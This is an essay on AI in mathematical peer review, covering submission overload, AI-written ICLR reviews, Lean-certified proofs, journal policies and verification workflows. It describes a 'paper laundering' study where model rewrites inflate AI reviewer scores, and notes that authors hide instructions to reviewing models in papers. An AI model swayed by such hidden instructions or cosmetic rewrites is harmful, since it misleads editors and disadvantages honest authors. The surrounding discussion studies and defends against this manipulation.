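Editors are under pressure from rising submissions. *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (Harlev, 2026) reports that monthly arXiv submissions have almost doubled since 2025 in the most affected fields, such as combinatorics. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, gives similar figures for computing in a blog post, *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*. ACL, a language technology conference, received more than 17,000 papers in its latest submission round, up from about 10,000 in the round before. TMLR, a machine learning journal, now receives 500 papers in 19 days, which used to take about 60 days. Even careful use of AI adds to the load. In the benign case that Craven describes, a mathematician using a model as an assistant finishes a paper in half the time.

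Overloaded reviewers already hand work to machines, at least in computer science. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detector classified 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference, as AI-generated. The organisers of ICML 2026 found that about 1% of reviews broke a ban on language models that the reviewers had agreed to, and rejected 497 papers in response.

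But a selective editor can't choose papers by correctness certificates alone. Suppose again that a journal receives 1,000 papers, 60 of which contain a major error, and has room for 100. A perfect check removes the 60 and leaves 940, so the editor must still reject 840 correct papers for other reasons. As authors get better at checking their own drafts, fewer submissions will contain major errors, and the check will narrow the pool even less.

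Certificates could therefore replace judgement only where nobody has to choose between correct papers, such as at a journal that publishes every correct paper or on a hiring committee that just counts them. A selective journal that runs out of experts is more likely to use a model to score its submissions.

Checks can lead authors to improve their papers. MathArena found fewer errors in papers from August and September, probably in part because authors had begun checking their drafts first, as Proofs and Prompts reported. The collapse argument also depends on authors neglecting something, and the evidence for this is mostly testimony. Amit Harlev, a PhD student at Cornell, used AI to solve an open problem in queueing theory and verified the proof. Harlev then spent three weeks with an advisor looking for the idea that made the argument natural, and partway through began to worry that someone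 else would publish first. At Craven's rate of two a day, a less patient author could have produced 30 papers on minor problems in that time. Harlev calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each author gains by cutting corners but everyone loses if they all do.

Nobody has yet reported a mathematics journal accepting papers on a certificate alone, so the collapse as a whole is still a prediction.

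### AI reviews at ICLR 2026

There is better evidence about what happens when machines score papers. Baumann and colleagues analysed all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers under review at ICLR 2026. They also had AI agents write new reviews of 60 randomly chosen papers.

To compare two reviews, they used an OpenAI model to turn each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar content get similar vectors. The similarity of two reviews is the cosine of the angle between their vectors *u* and *v*:

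sim(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Baumann and colleagues measured how alike a single paper's reviews are by averaging over all pairs of reviews (six pairs for a paper with four reviews). In the first row of the table, "human" includes reviews that people wrote with some help from AI.

| Measure | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
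| Similarity across papers, all ICLR reviews | 0.467 | 0.486 |
| Similarity across papers, 60 papers | 0.470 | 0.646 (GPT-5.1), 0.553 (Claude) |
| Similarity within a paper, 60 papers | 0.811 | 0.882 |
| Average score out of 10 | 4.3 | 7.3 (GPT), 6.1 (Claude) |

Baumann and colleagues call the extra similarity a "hivemind effect". The effect is small among the conference's real reviews. If both sets of similarities follow bell curves of equal width, a random pair of AI reviews would be more alike than a random pair of other reviews about 58% of the time. For reviews of the same paper in the 60-paper experiment, this would happen about 85% of the time. Some of the extra similarity comes from stock phrases. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews for 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared for fewer than 1%.

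The agents in the experiment all worked from one prompt, whereas reviewers using chatbots privately would have written many different ones. This difference probably explains part of the gap between 58% and 85%. It also makes the experiment a better guide to what would happen if a publisher installed one system for all its journals.

If a lemma is false, every referee should report it, so similar reviews are not always a bad sign. Agreement does more harm on questions of taste, or when the reviewers share a mistake. The AI scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. Baumann and colleagues argue that human errors partly cancel out because they differ from person to person, while models trained on similar data tend to make the same errors.

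An author whose paper bores one referee can currently send it to another journal and get a different person's opinion. If every journal used the same model, the second opinion would mostly repeat the first. Little variety would be lost within each journal, because a mathematics journal usually gets only one full report per paper.

The AI scores were also worse at predicting which papers the conference accepted. On 8,015 papers with both kinds of review, the average human score ranked a random accepted paper above a random rejected one 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the average AI score. This comparison favours people somewhat, because the organisers who decided had read the reviews and may have discounted any that looked machine-written.

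Baumann and colleagues then tested "paper laundering", their term for raising a paper's review scores without improving the research. In a single request, they gave a model a paper's source file and its AI review and asked for a rewrite. They sent the result back to the AI reviewers without anyone looking at the changes. They tried all 24 combinations of four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models on the same 60 papers. Scores rose by 0.45 points on average on a scale from 1 to 10, for about 25 cents per paper. The increase was statistically significant in nearly every combination, and was usually larger when the reviewer was a GPT model, like the rewriters.

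They examined the edits to show that the gains were cosmetic. The rewritten papers contained more hedging words, such as "may" and "typically", and more emphatic words, such as "strong" and "robust". The more substantial changes were mostly invented interpretations that the experiments did not support. This argument is fairly convincing, although a clearer paper may deserve a slightly higher score. Having people rate both versions blind would provide stronger evidence.

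The rewriting also made the papers more alike, raising the average similarity between their abstracts and introductions from 0.497 to 0.529. If every author rewrote their papers this way, nobody would gain an advantage, but the papers would read more alike. Some authors have gone further and hidden instructions to reviewing models in their papers, which most conferences forbid.

None of this involved mathematics, and changing the prose around a false lemma cannot make it true or alter a proof assistant's verdict. But the case for a theorem's significance is mostly prose in the introduction, so this kind of rewriting could sway a model that scores significance.

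### Review as a reward

Baumann and colleagues conclude that AI systems should not write reviews until they preserve variety and resist gaming. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, shares their concern about gaming but thinks any AI reviewer can be gamed. In Hullman's view, designing an automated review system means designing a reward, because any check that influences which papers get attention also influences what researchers do next.

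The reasoning comes from the economics of principals and agents. The journal is the principal. It wants good mathematics but cannot observe quality directly, so it rewards something it can observe. The author is the agent, and moves effort towards whatever is rewarded. Suppose an author has a finished proof and 40 hours to spend. The author could formalise the proof or look for a shorter argument that shows why the theorem is true. If the editor will see only whether a certificate exists, the sensible choice is to formalise. The author has done nothing dishonest, but readers never get the shorter argument.

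Hullman separates two uses of automated checks. Integrity filtering tests whether a paper is what it claims to be, for example by looking for plagiarism and fake references. Epistemic filtering uses detectable signs to judge how good the research is. Hullman examined 23 recent papers that propose such signs, including statistical significance and whether researchers announced their analysis in advance. She argues that none of the usual signs is a reliable general guide to scientific value. Good new ideas can also fail the usual tests at first. For example, Copernicus's model of the solar system was simpler than the old Earth-centred one but initially less accurate.

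Hullman writes mainly about fields that rely on data. In mathematics, a Lean certificate is much better than any of those signs because it establishes that the formal theorem is true. It becomes an epistemic filter only when an editor treats it as a mark of quality, for example by giving formalised papers priority. That would favour fields that Mathlib covers well and authors who can afford the computing, even if their theorems are uninteresting.

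Hullman proposes that the developers of a check state what it detects, what that is supposed to indicate, how it should affect the decision, and how authors are likely to adapt. For a Lean certificate, they might say that it shows the formal theorem is true, and that it should save the referee from checking the proof but should not move the paper up the queue. They might also warn that authors will choose theorems that are easy to state in Lean. This would not stop authors from adapting, but editors would know what to look for.

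Dolores-Cuenca, a postdoctoral researcher at Yonsei University, warns that a new kind of paper mill could exploit the present incentives. Existing mills write fake research papers and sell them to scientists, and they account for at least 2% of submissions across the sciences, according to a study Dolores-Cuenca cites. The new kind would train a program to recognise important questions, have other programs attempt them in bulk, and sell authorship of the solutions that a proof assistant accepted.

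The papers from such a mill would be correct and, if the first program worked, worth publishing. But the mill would damage hiring, promotion and grants by letting people get credit for work they had bought. Journals have no step for checking whether an author wrote a paper or even understands it. Some of the experts Dolores-Cuenca consulted thought such mills plausible within a few years, but nobody has reported finding one. OpenAI used a similar process to produce its October release, but did not sell the work.

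A system that generates theorems but cannot recognise important questions would produce correct but pointless results. This can happen even when nobody is trying to cheat. When Google DeepMind's Aletheia attempted the open Erdős problems, Feng and colleagues found 63 technically correct solutions among 200 candidates, but 50 of those addressed a misreading of the problem. A check of the proofs alone would have passed all 63.

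### What an unread proof contributes

The geometer and Fields medallist William Thurston gave the best-known account of what a purely mechanical standard would leave out. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston (1994) argues that mathematicians make progress by advancing human understanding of mathematics, rather than by proving theorems. One of his examples is the controversy over the first proof of the four-colour theorem, which used a huge computer calculation. He thought that few people doubted the result, and that mathematicians wanted to understand the proof as well as to know that the theorem was true.

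*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people often quote Thurston's essay without its context. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics in 1993, and one of their examples was Thurston's geometrization theorem, a great insight whose proof he never fully published. Thurston was therefore defending work that people could understand but not fully check, which is the opposite of a machine-checked proof that nobody understands.

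Thurston's view is influential, but it does not represent the whole profession. Jaffe and Quinn replied in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994) that understanding comes on many levels, and that a mathematician of Thurston's extraordinary power should be careful about generalising from his own experience. Thomas Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that he values mathematics above all for its consistency and its reliability in support of science. Hanna and Larvor, in *As Thurston Says* (2020), object to settling such questions by quoting famous mathematicians at all, because studies show that mathematicians' opinions about their practice differ and change.

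A more useful position is that mathematics needs both logical proofs, which a machine can check, and intelligible proofs, which give people ideas they can use elsewhere. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) draw this distinction in *After Math*. Mathematicians used to produce the two together, because nobody could construct a very complicated logical proof without first understanding why the theorem was true. Now a model can produce a logical proof without an intelligible one.

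A machine-checked proof may not give people an argument they can follow, and an argument they can follow doesn't settle the question if it has a gap. Two claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared on 20 November 2026 illustrate these problems. Levent Alpöge's was a Lean proof with no paper, while Alessandro Masullo's was a 940-page draft written without AI. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), readers using AI models reported problems in Masullo's draft within about eight hours.

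Alpöge's proof settled the Riemann Hypothesis, as the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed. Number theorists had proved many results that assume the hypothesis, and all of these now hold without the assumption, even if nobody understands the proof.

A certified proof also gives people and models something to work on. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, with the help of three AI systems, wrote a guide to the proof, posting a 164-page version on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day. The guide is far from complete. Rubinstein (2026) explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it does not prove outright. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a new version of the Lean proof that cut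 it from 17 million lines to about 76,000. Rubinstein checked it and confirmed that it proves the same theorems.

A proof written only for a proof assistant can become far longer than it needs to be. The original proof was about 60,000 pages long, and Alpöge suspected that most of it was unnecessary. Alpöge later called the figure of 250,000 pages for the written version a joke, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A human referee would have sent the proof back, but Lean does not reject a proof for being padded.

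People are working hard to understand this proof because the theorem is so famous. Few of the results in OpenAI's October release will be studied as closely. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call that release "industrial pollution". In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing it. They now add that a flood of unread manuscripts will exhaust the attention this process depends on.

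Their conclusion seems too strong. A Lean file in an archive takes up nobody's time until somebody wants the theorem, and then it may be very useful. The problem arises when journals receive unread proofs that look like any other paper. Clear labels would help. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) listed three AI-assisted results that came out on the same day in order of how "digested" they were, starting with a readable paper that also had a Lean proof and ending with Alpöge's files.

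However, a readable paper accompanied by a Lean file may not explain the proof that Lean checked. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. A referee who skipped the written proof because of the Lean check would leave it unchecked.

### Whether human refereeing is worth protecting

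The collapse argument assumes that the present system judges papers well enough to be worth saving. Michael Goldman, a mathematician at the French research agency CNRS, doubts it. Goldman (2026), in *Do We Still Need Mathematical Journals?*, goes through five functions of a journal and finds little left for it to do:

- **Making results available and establishing who was first.** arXiv already does both.
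- **Checking correctness.** Many referees skim the introduction and write a hasty report after months or years. Goldman now trusts a language model's audit more than a human one, including his own.
- **Helping people choose what to read.** Specialists find papers through arXiv and colleagues long before publication. The median time from submission to acceptance is 12.2 months at *Advances in Mathematics* and 17.0 at the *Annals of Applied Probability*.
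- **Serving as a measure of quality for hiring, promotion and funding.** Goldman thinks that this is now the main function, and a bad one.

Goldman concludes that mathematicians no longer need journals, but admits to having no idea how committees should evaluate people instead, which is a serious gap. Hiring committees are short of time too, and without journals they would look for another quick signal, most obviously certificates and machine scores. Abolishing journals could therefore bring on the collapse that people fear. It would also take away the one reader that refereeing now gives an unknown author.

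In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the former mathematician David Bessis argues that the old system already rewarded a substitute for what mathematicians value. The real product of mathematics is new concepts, he says, but careers depend on theorems. Bessis considers two definitions in an unpublished manuscript his best work, but he owes much of his reputation to using one of them to prove a well-known conjecture. Rewarding theorems did little harm while nobody could prove a big conjecture without a new idea. OpenAI's October theorem on the zeta function, which relied on known ideas, suggests that a major theorem is no longer reliable evidence of a new idea.

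A more hopeful reply is that certification frees people to judge what matters. Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026) that mathematicians used to rely largely on the difficulty of problems to make this judgement, and must now decide openly what counts as good research. To critics who may call this changing the standards unfairly, he answers that nobody would blame appraisers for lowering the price of gold if someone discovered how to make it.

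Suppose a referee spends nine hours on a paper, six of them checking the proof. If a program took over all the checking, the same referees could judge three times as many papers in the same time, which would more than cover the doubling in combinatorics. But they would have to choose to spend the saved time on refereeing. Goldman no longer intends to spend hours checking papers, and is undecided about whether to referee at all.

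### Crediting only what the tools cannot do

Qi Guo, a mathematician at Renmin University of China, proposes a different way to stop authors from being rewarded for cheap proofs. Under the scheme in Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, a referee subtracts every part of a paper that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if the author did it by hand. If *C* is the set of things that a paper contributes and *R*(*t*) is the set that the tools can reproduce at time *t*, the author gets credit for

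*C* \ *R*(*t*)

which means whatever is in *C* but not in *R*(*t*). Guo expects this to include choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating concepts and taking responsibility for the result.

The scheme is attractive because it treats every paper alike, so nobody has to guess from the prose whether a model wrote it. It would also remove the incentive to mass-produce papers, since anything a standard tool can turn out by the hundred would earn no credit.

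But *R*(*t*) grows quickly. Harlev reports that in early June 2026 most people at a queueing conference seemed to think that AI could not yet solve interesting problems in their field. GPT-5.6 later proved one of the field's better-known conjectures in a single attempt. An author who had proved that conjecture by hand and submitted the proof in June could have lost the credit before a referee read it. A journal could fix *t* at the submission date, but because papers can wait a year or more, it would have to keep old models running to apply the test.

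It is also unclear what counts as reproducing a result. A referee who gives a model the theorem and asks for a proof has already supplied part of the discovery. In the non-sofic proof, for example, the main novelty was the statement of the key step. A test that gives the model such a statement will subtract too much, while one that gives it only the general problem may subtract too little. The outcome will also depend on how many attempts the referee allows and whether the model has already read the paper.

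Braverman's essay suggests a more basic objection, that people are the reference point for mathematics and "not a runner being chased". Under Guo's scheme, an author could lose all credit for a beautiful explanation when a new model comes out, even though the explanation would be just as useful to readers. Guo does limit the scheme to measuring human contributions, so a paper could still be valuable mathematics even if its author received little credit.

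Authors would adapt to this test too. The surest way to score well would be to work on whatever current models are bad at, whether or not it matters to anyone.

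## Dividing the work between machines and people

An editor setting up a review process must decide how much of the referee's job to give to a program. Jayaram and colleagues, who built Google's PAT, describe four levels of collaboration, modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. The program has more influence over the decision at each higher level.

### From author's tool to full automation

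At the lowest level, the program is a tool for authors. They run it on a draft, as they did in the STOC and ICML trials, and remain responsible for everything they submit. Journals then receive papers with fewer errors. But the check also removes the careless mistakes that referees used to take as signs of a weak paper, so Jayaram and colleagues expect that referees will have to work harder to tell strong papers from weak ones that have been tidied up. This could matter a good deal in mathematics, where referees let suspicion guide their reading.

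Referees can use the program to understand the paper, look for flaws and draft the report. This gets them started faster, but they may end up checking the program's objections instead of the proof. A referee who has hidden their use of the program may also defend a nonsensical objection when the author replies, because withdrawing it might reveal where it came from. Jayaram and colleagues suggest letting authors flag objections that the program probably invented, so that they get another look.

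A program can also act as a supporting reviewer. It writes a complete report without seeing the human ones, covers only objective matters such as whether the proofs hold, and leaves the decision to a person. In a variant, it also gives a rating or a recommendation. A conference that now collects four human reports per paper could have programs write two of them, or all four. That would save many hours, but false objections could more easily lead to a paper's rejection. Mathematics journals are less able to do this, because most get only one full report per paper, and replacing it would leave the paper with no human referee.

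With full automation, the program decides whether to accept a paper. Jayaram and colleagues think this may become reasonable because human decisions are so noisy. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the two committees disagreed on 23% of the papers. If each had accepted 22.7% of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 35% (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). But consistency helps only if the program is usually right, because a consistent program that wrongly rejects a good paper will reject it every time.

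Jayaram and colleagues suggest trying fully automated review where the stakes are lower, on a public server they call AIrXiv. It would host only papers that had passed automated review, and these would rank somewhere between preprints and journal articles. The group also worries that automated reviewers would narrow the range of opinion, as the similarity of AI reviews at ICLR suggests.

An editor can choose a different level of automation for each part of the review. A journal could use a program as a supporting reviewer for correctness, as a search tool for novelty, and not at all for significance.

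### Three arrangements already tried

STOC and ICML gave authors automated feedback privately before submission. This is the safest arrangement because only the authors see false objections, and they are best able to dismiss them. Most authors who answered the surveys wanted to use the tool again. The arrangement also gives authors who can't afford the best models the same check as those who can. But it gives the editor no information about any particular paper.

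The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence used an AI program to help review papers for its 2026 conference, AAAI-26. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human ones. The program gave no scores and replaced no reviewers. It examined each paper in five stages, including one for correctness, then criticised and revised its own draft. It could run Python code to test the mathematics and search the web for related work. The reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered by donating computing.

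Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires about individual reviews. They rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest gap for identifying technical errors (0.67 points on a five-point scale). They also thought the AI reviews made more technical errors and exaggerated minor issues. The comparison is probably biased slightly toward the AI reviews, because only the human reviews came with ratings that could get a paper rejected, which gave authors more reason to resent them. The gaps were larger among authors than among committee members.

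Of the committee members who responded, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said that it had changed their view of the paper. In written comments about the pilot, the most common complaint was that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly. It also misread some equations, which would be a much bigger problem for a mathematics journal.

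Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on errors deliberately inserted into papers. It found 76% of those affecting correctness, compared with 61% for a single request. For errors in how a paper presented its significance, the stage devoted to significance found 53%, but the final review mentioned only 45%. An editor should keep the output of every stage, because the final review may omit faults that an earlier stage found.

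In the remaining arrangement, which nobody chose, referees use models on their own initiative. This apparently happened on a large scale at ICLR 2026, although Jayaram and colleagues note that the conference's policies forbade it. It has the same risks as a supporting reviewer, but the model isn't identified as one. The editor may believe that an expert has read the proof when no one has, and the author doesn't know whether to answer a person or a program. A ban doesn't solve this if referees can break it undetected, but an editor who supplies an official machine report at least removes one reason to break it.

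### What the rules allow

An editor at a London Mathematical Society journal could not copy AAAI's arrangement. Under the society's policy page *Artificial Intelligence*, updated in November 2025, it is misconduct for anyone, including an editor, to upload a manuscript under review to an AI tool. A referee may use AI to polish the wording of a finished report, but must declare this and keep the manuscript out of the tool. Authors have much more freedom and may even use AI to construct or verify proofs, provided they declare it and take full responsibility for the paper.

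Several other organisations have similar rules:

- **SIAM**, the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics, forbids referees to upload papers to ChatGPT or similar models, according to a policy guide from the scientific illustration company BioRender.
- **Wiley**, a large publisher, bans uploading even part of a manuscript. The American Journal of Political Science's *AJPS AI Policy*, updated in August 2026, applies this rule but lets referees ask a model general questions about methods.
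- **The American Astronomical Society** requires referees to read the whole paper carefully, whatever tools they use, according to AAS's *Guidelines for Use of AI and LLMs in Manuscript Refereeing*.

Wiley's distinction would be hard to apply in mathematics. A referee who asks whether a lemma holds for all finite graphs is asking a general question, but the lemma may be the paper's main new idea.

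At least one journal close to mathematics is more permissive. The INFORMS Journal on Computing's *Reviewing and Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy*, revised on 30 November 2026, allows AI to assist in evaluating a manuscript under certain conditions, but not to replace scholarly judgement. Chris Tang, vice-president of publications at INFORMS, a society for operations research, gave its members stricter advice in an undated message, asking them to review papers themselves without uploading them.

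The usual reason for these bans is confidentiality, which is a weaker reason in mathematics than in most fields because authors have often already posted the paper on arXiv. Only its submission to this journal and the referee's name and opinion are still secret. A referee who pastes a public preprint into a chatbot reveals little about the mathematics, but if the paper hasn't been posted, the referee could expose an unpublished idea to a company that also produces mathematics.

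A mathematics journal could adopt a rule from medical publishing. The ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* tells editors and reviewers not to upload manuscripts to systems that can't assure confidentiality, unless the authors explicitly permit it. A journal could ask for permission on its submission form and sign a contract that bars the supplier from keeping a copy or training models on the text. It could also run an open model on its own computers, so that it doesn't send manuscripts to a supplier. Using an open model may mean accepting a weaker checker, since GPT-6 Astra was far ahead of the other models in MathErrataBench.

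### What the Leiden Declaration asks for

The fullest statement from mathematicians is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which appeared on 2 June 2026 and which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. In it, Alper, Barany and colleagues leave publishers to decide whether a journal may run a program on its submissions, and ask mathematical societies to take the lead in writing guidelines. They say a referee who is allowed to use AI should disclose how they used it and take responsibility for any significant recommendation.

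The declaration calls on mathematicians to judge work by "shared standards of depth, difficulty, and significance". It warns that people may choose research questions because machines can handle them, and that companies may announce results in press releases before anyone can examine them properly. Difficulty has become an awkward standard, since a model may now solve in a few hours a problem that people couldn't solve for decades. But the declaration's practical suggestions are useful to an editor, and include requiring a human description of the central arguments that a machine found, and formal verification where appropriate.

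The declaration places responsibility for correctness "exclusively with the human authors". That covers errors in the paper but not in the referee report. If a journal rejects a sound paper because a program invented an objection, the author has done nothing wrong, and the program can't apologise or lose its reputation. The editor is responsible for the rejection, having chosen the program and acted on its report.

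### One paper from submission to decision

Suppose a combinatorialist submits a 40-page paper whose main theorem covers every whole number *n* ≥ 2, together with a Lean proof.

The author has already run a checker on the draft. It showed that Lemma 4 fails for *n* = 2, so the author added the condition *n* ≥ 3. On the submission form, the author names the checker, allows the journal to run another, and explains the central idea of the proof in a page of plain prose.

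The journal then runs a checker from a different company, because the author's own would probably miss the same errors again. The editor supplies the source file instead of the PDF, so that no bars or subscripts go missing, and has someone check it for hidden instructions to the model. Each serious objection must include a counterexample or identify the exact step and the hypothesis that fails. The report contains no score and four objections, one of which is important. The author fixed a local error by adding a condition that excludes *n* = 2, but still uses Lemma 4 with *n* = 2 on page 31, so the fix created a structural error.

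The author sees the report before any referee does and has two weeks to reply. The author accepts the objection about page 31 and writes two paragraphs that handle *n* = 2 separately. Two other objections come from misreading a convention on page 3, and the author points to the line. The author disputes the fourth objection, that a step lacks justification. The editor can confirm the misreadings in minutes and needs an expert only for the disputed step and the new paragraphs.

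Someone who reads Lean now audits the formal statement. The journal asks for the files in a public archive with proper comments, as the London Mathematical Society's *Computer Aided Proofs* has required for code since 2024. The auditor compiles the files, prints the axioms, and compares the formal theorem with the printed one. The formal version assumes *n* ≥ 3. The model that wrote it needed this condition to complete the proof, and the author hadn't noticed. So Lean has confirmed the theorem except when *n* = 2, which depends entirely on the two new paragraphs.

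The editor asks two specialists whether the result is new and whether it matters. They get the paper, the author's page of explanation and a list of similar theorems from a literature search, but not the machine report, which might influence their opinion. After giving an opinion on significance, one of them also agrees to read the two paragraphs and the disputed step. A journal that rejects most correct papers should ask for these opinions before the formal audit, since an audit can take a specialist days.

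The editor then decides and writes the reasons without quoting the program. If the journal publishes the paper, it states in a note which parts Lean checked, which a person read and which only a language model examined. A reader who wants to rely on page 31 can then see how thoroughly it was checked.

| Step | Who answers for a mistake | Sign that the step has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Author's check | The author | The journal's checker finds obvious errors that the declared check should have caught |
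| Machine report | The editor who chose the program | Authors refute most serious objections, or readers find errors in papers with clean reports |
| Author's reply | The author, and the editor who accepts it | The author has reworded the passage, but the same counterexample still works |
| Formal audit | The auditor, by name | A reader finds a case that the printed theorem covers and the formal one excludes |
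| Specialists' opinions | Each specialist, to the editor | Someone finds the theorem in an older paper, or an opinion could apply to any paper in the field |
| Decision | The editor | The editor can't explain the decision without the machine report |

Some of these signs are visible only if somebody keeps records. An editor who doesn't record how often authors refute the program's objections will not notice when an update makes the program worse.

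### Paying for human reading

Even in this process, several people must read parts of the paper, and the large number of machine-written results has made their time scarcer. On 15 October 2026 the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a programme to help mathematicians deal with AI, to which the foundation, OpenAI and Anthropic will together contribute $15 million in money and resources. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that the foundation will choose among proposals for workshops, conferences and other activities, partly to develop standards for reviewing AI-assisted results. OpenAI is contributing $5 million. 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026) reports that Anthropic is also contributing $5 million, including computing and access to Claude, but EconoTimes found no separate figure for Anthropic in the announcements.

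OpenAI's October collection held 719 manuscripts after the three withdrawals. If its $5 million went entirely to reading them, that would be about $7,000 per manuscript. For a paper that takes the usual eight to ten hours, this works out to between $700 and $870 an hour for work that is normally unpaid. For one that takes six weeks of full-time work, as the hardest papers can, it is about $29 an hour. The programme doesn't plan to spend the money this way, but these figures suggest that money is not the main obstacle, at least for papers of ordinary difficulty.

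Finding willing experts is harder. First Proof paid its graders, but one of its organisers, the Harvard mathematician Lauren Williams, told Scientific American that grading an AI-generated solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task". A group called the Association for Human Mathematics objects to the arrangement, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done", according to Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026). Others have volunteered. Torres (2026), in *No. 031*, reports that on 24 October Terence Tao announced a public repository where mathematicians can annotate and revise OpenAI's write-ups by specialty.

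Torres also points out that the companies supplying the tools are helping to fund the standards for using them. The foundation controls the awards, which gives some protection. A journal can protect itself further by testing any checker on its past papers, including ones with known errors, before relying on a standard that the checker's maker helped to fund.

### Where an expert's hour does most good

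Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, treat expert reading as a cost to minimise. A program sorts a pile of candidate proofs, and people read only those it passes. Valid proofs of hard problems are rare, so the program may wrongly reject only a small share of them. Let *p* be the share of candidates that are valid, *r* the share of invalid ones that the program rejects, and *m* the share of valid ones that it rejects by mistake. For each valid proof that gets through, people read on average

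1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *m*))

candidates.

In the method of Nie and colleagues, one model looks for possible errors in the whole proof and in smaller and smaller pieces of it. Another model then decides, for each suspected error separately, whether it is real and whether it is fatal. The program rejects a proof only if it confirms a fatal error. Nie and colleagues deliberately used weak models, to imitate problems that are too hard for the checker to solve. In their tests, the method sent people 46% fewer invalid proofs than repeated voting by the same model on the whole proof, and 57% fewer after extra training.

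On a set of research-level proofs, with *m* held to about 5%, one model rejected 36% of the invalid proofs by voting and 58% with the new method. If one candidate in ten is valid, people would read ten proofs for each valid one without a program, about seven with voting and about five with the new method. Nie and colleagues also ran their program on 11 OpenAI preprints and report mistakes in every one, so it would be sensible to run a program of this kind on the other manuscripts before people read them.

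By the same formula, sorting does little for an ordinary journal. If 94% of submissions have no major error, people who read everything will read only 1.06 papers for each sound one, so even a perfect program could save them at most 0.06 of a paper for each sound one. Sorting is worthwhile when a machine has produced the work. For example, only about one in 15 of Aletheia's candidate solutions to the Erdős problems correctly answered the intended question.

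An ordinary journal has to save referees' time within each paper instead. An expert's time is best spent on passages where a mistake would invalidate the proof of the main theorem and the machine evidence is weakest. In the combinatorics paper, these are the two paragraphs on *n* = 2, which Lean had not covered and the author had written in a hurry. In other papers, they might include a lemma on which two checkers disagree, or a theorem borrowed from a field that the author doesn't know well. An editor can send the referee a short list of such passages with the paper.

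The list should not fill all the referee's time, because an expert can't form a suspicion about the whole argument from four isolated passages. An editor who expects nine hours of work might assign five to the list and leave four for whatever looks suspicious.

Journals should also spend some of the saved time on papers with clean reports. By having referees read a random sample of these in full, a journal can estimate how many errors its checker misses. The sample has to be large. If referees read 50 papers and find no major error, the journal can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 6% of its clean papers contain one that a referee would find. At nine hours each, the 50 papers would take 450 hours, so journals that use the same checker would do better to pool their samples. The reading would also keep referees in practice. Jayaram and colleagues warn that people who leave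 the checking to programs may lose the skill.
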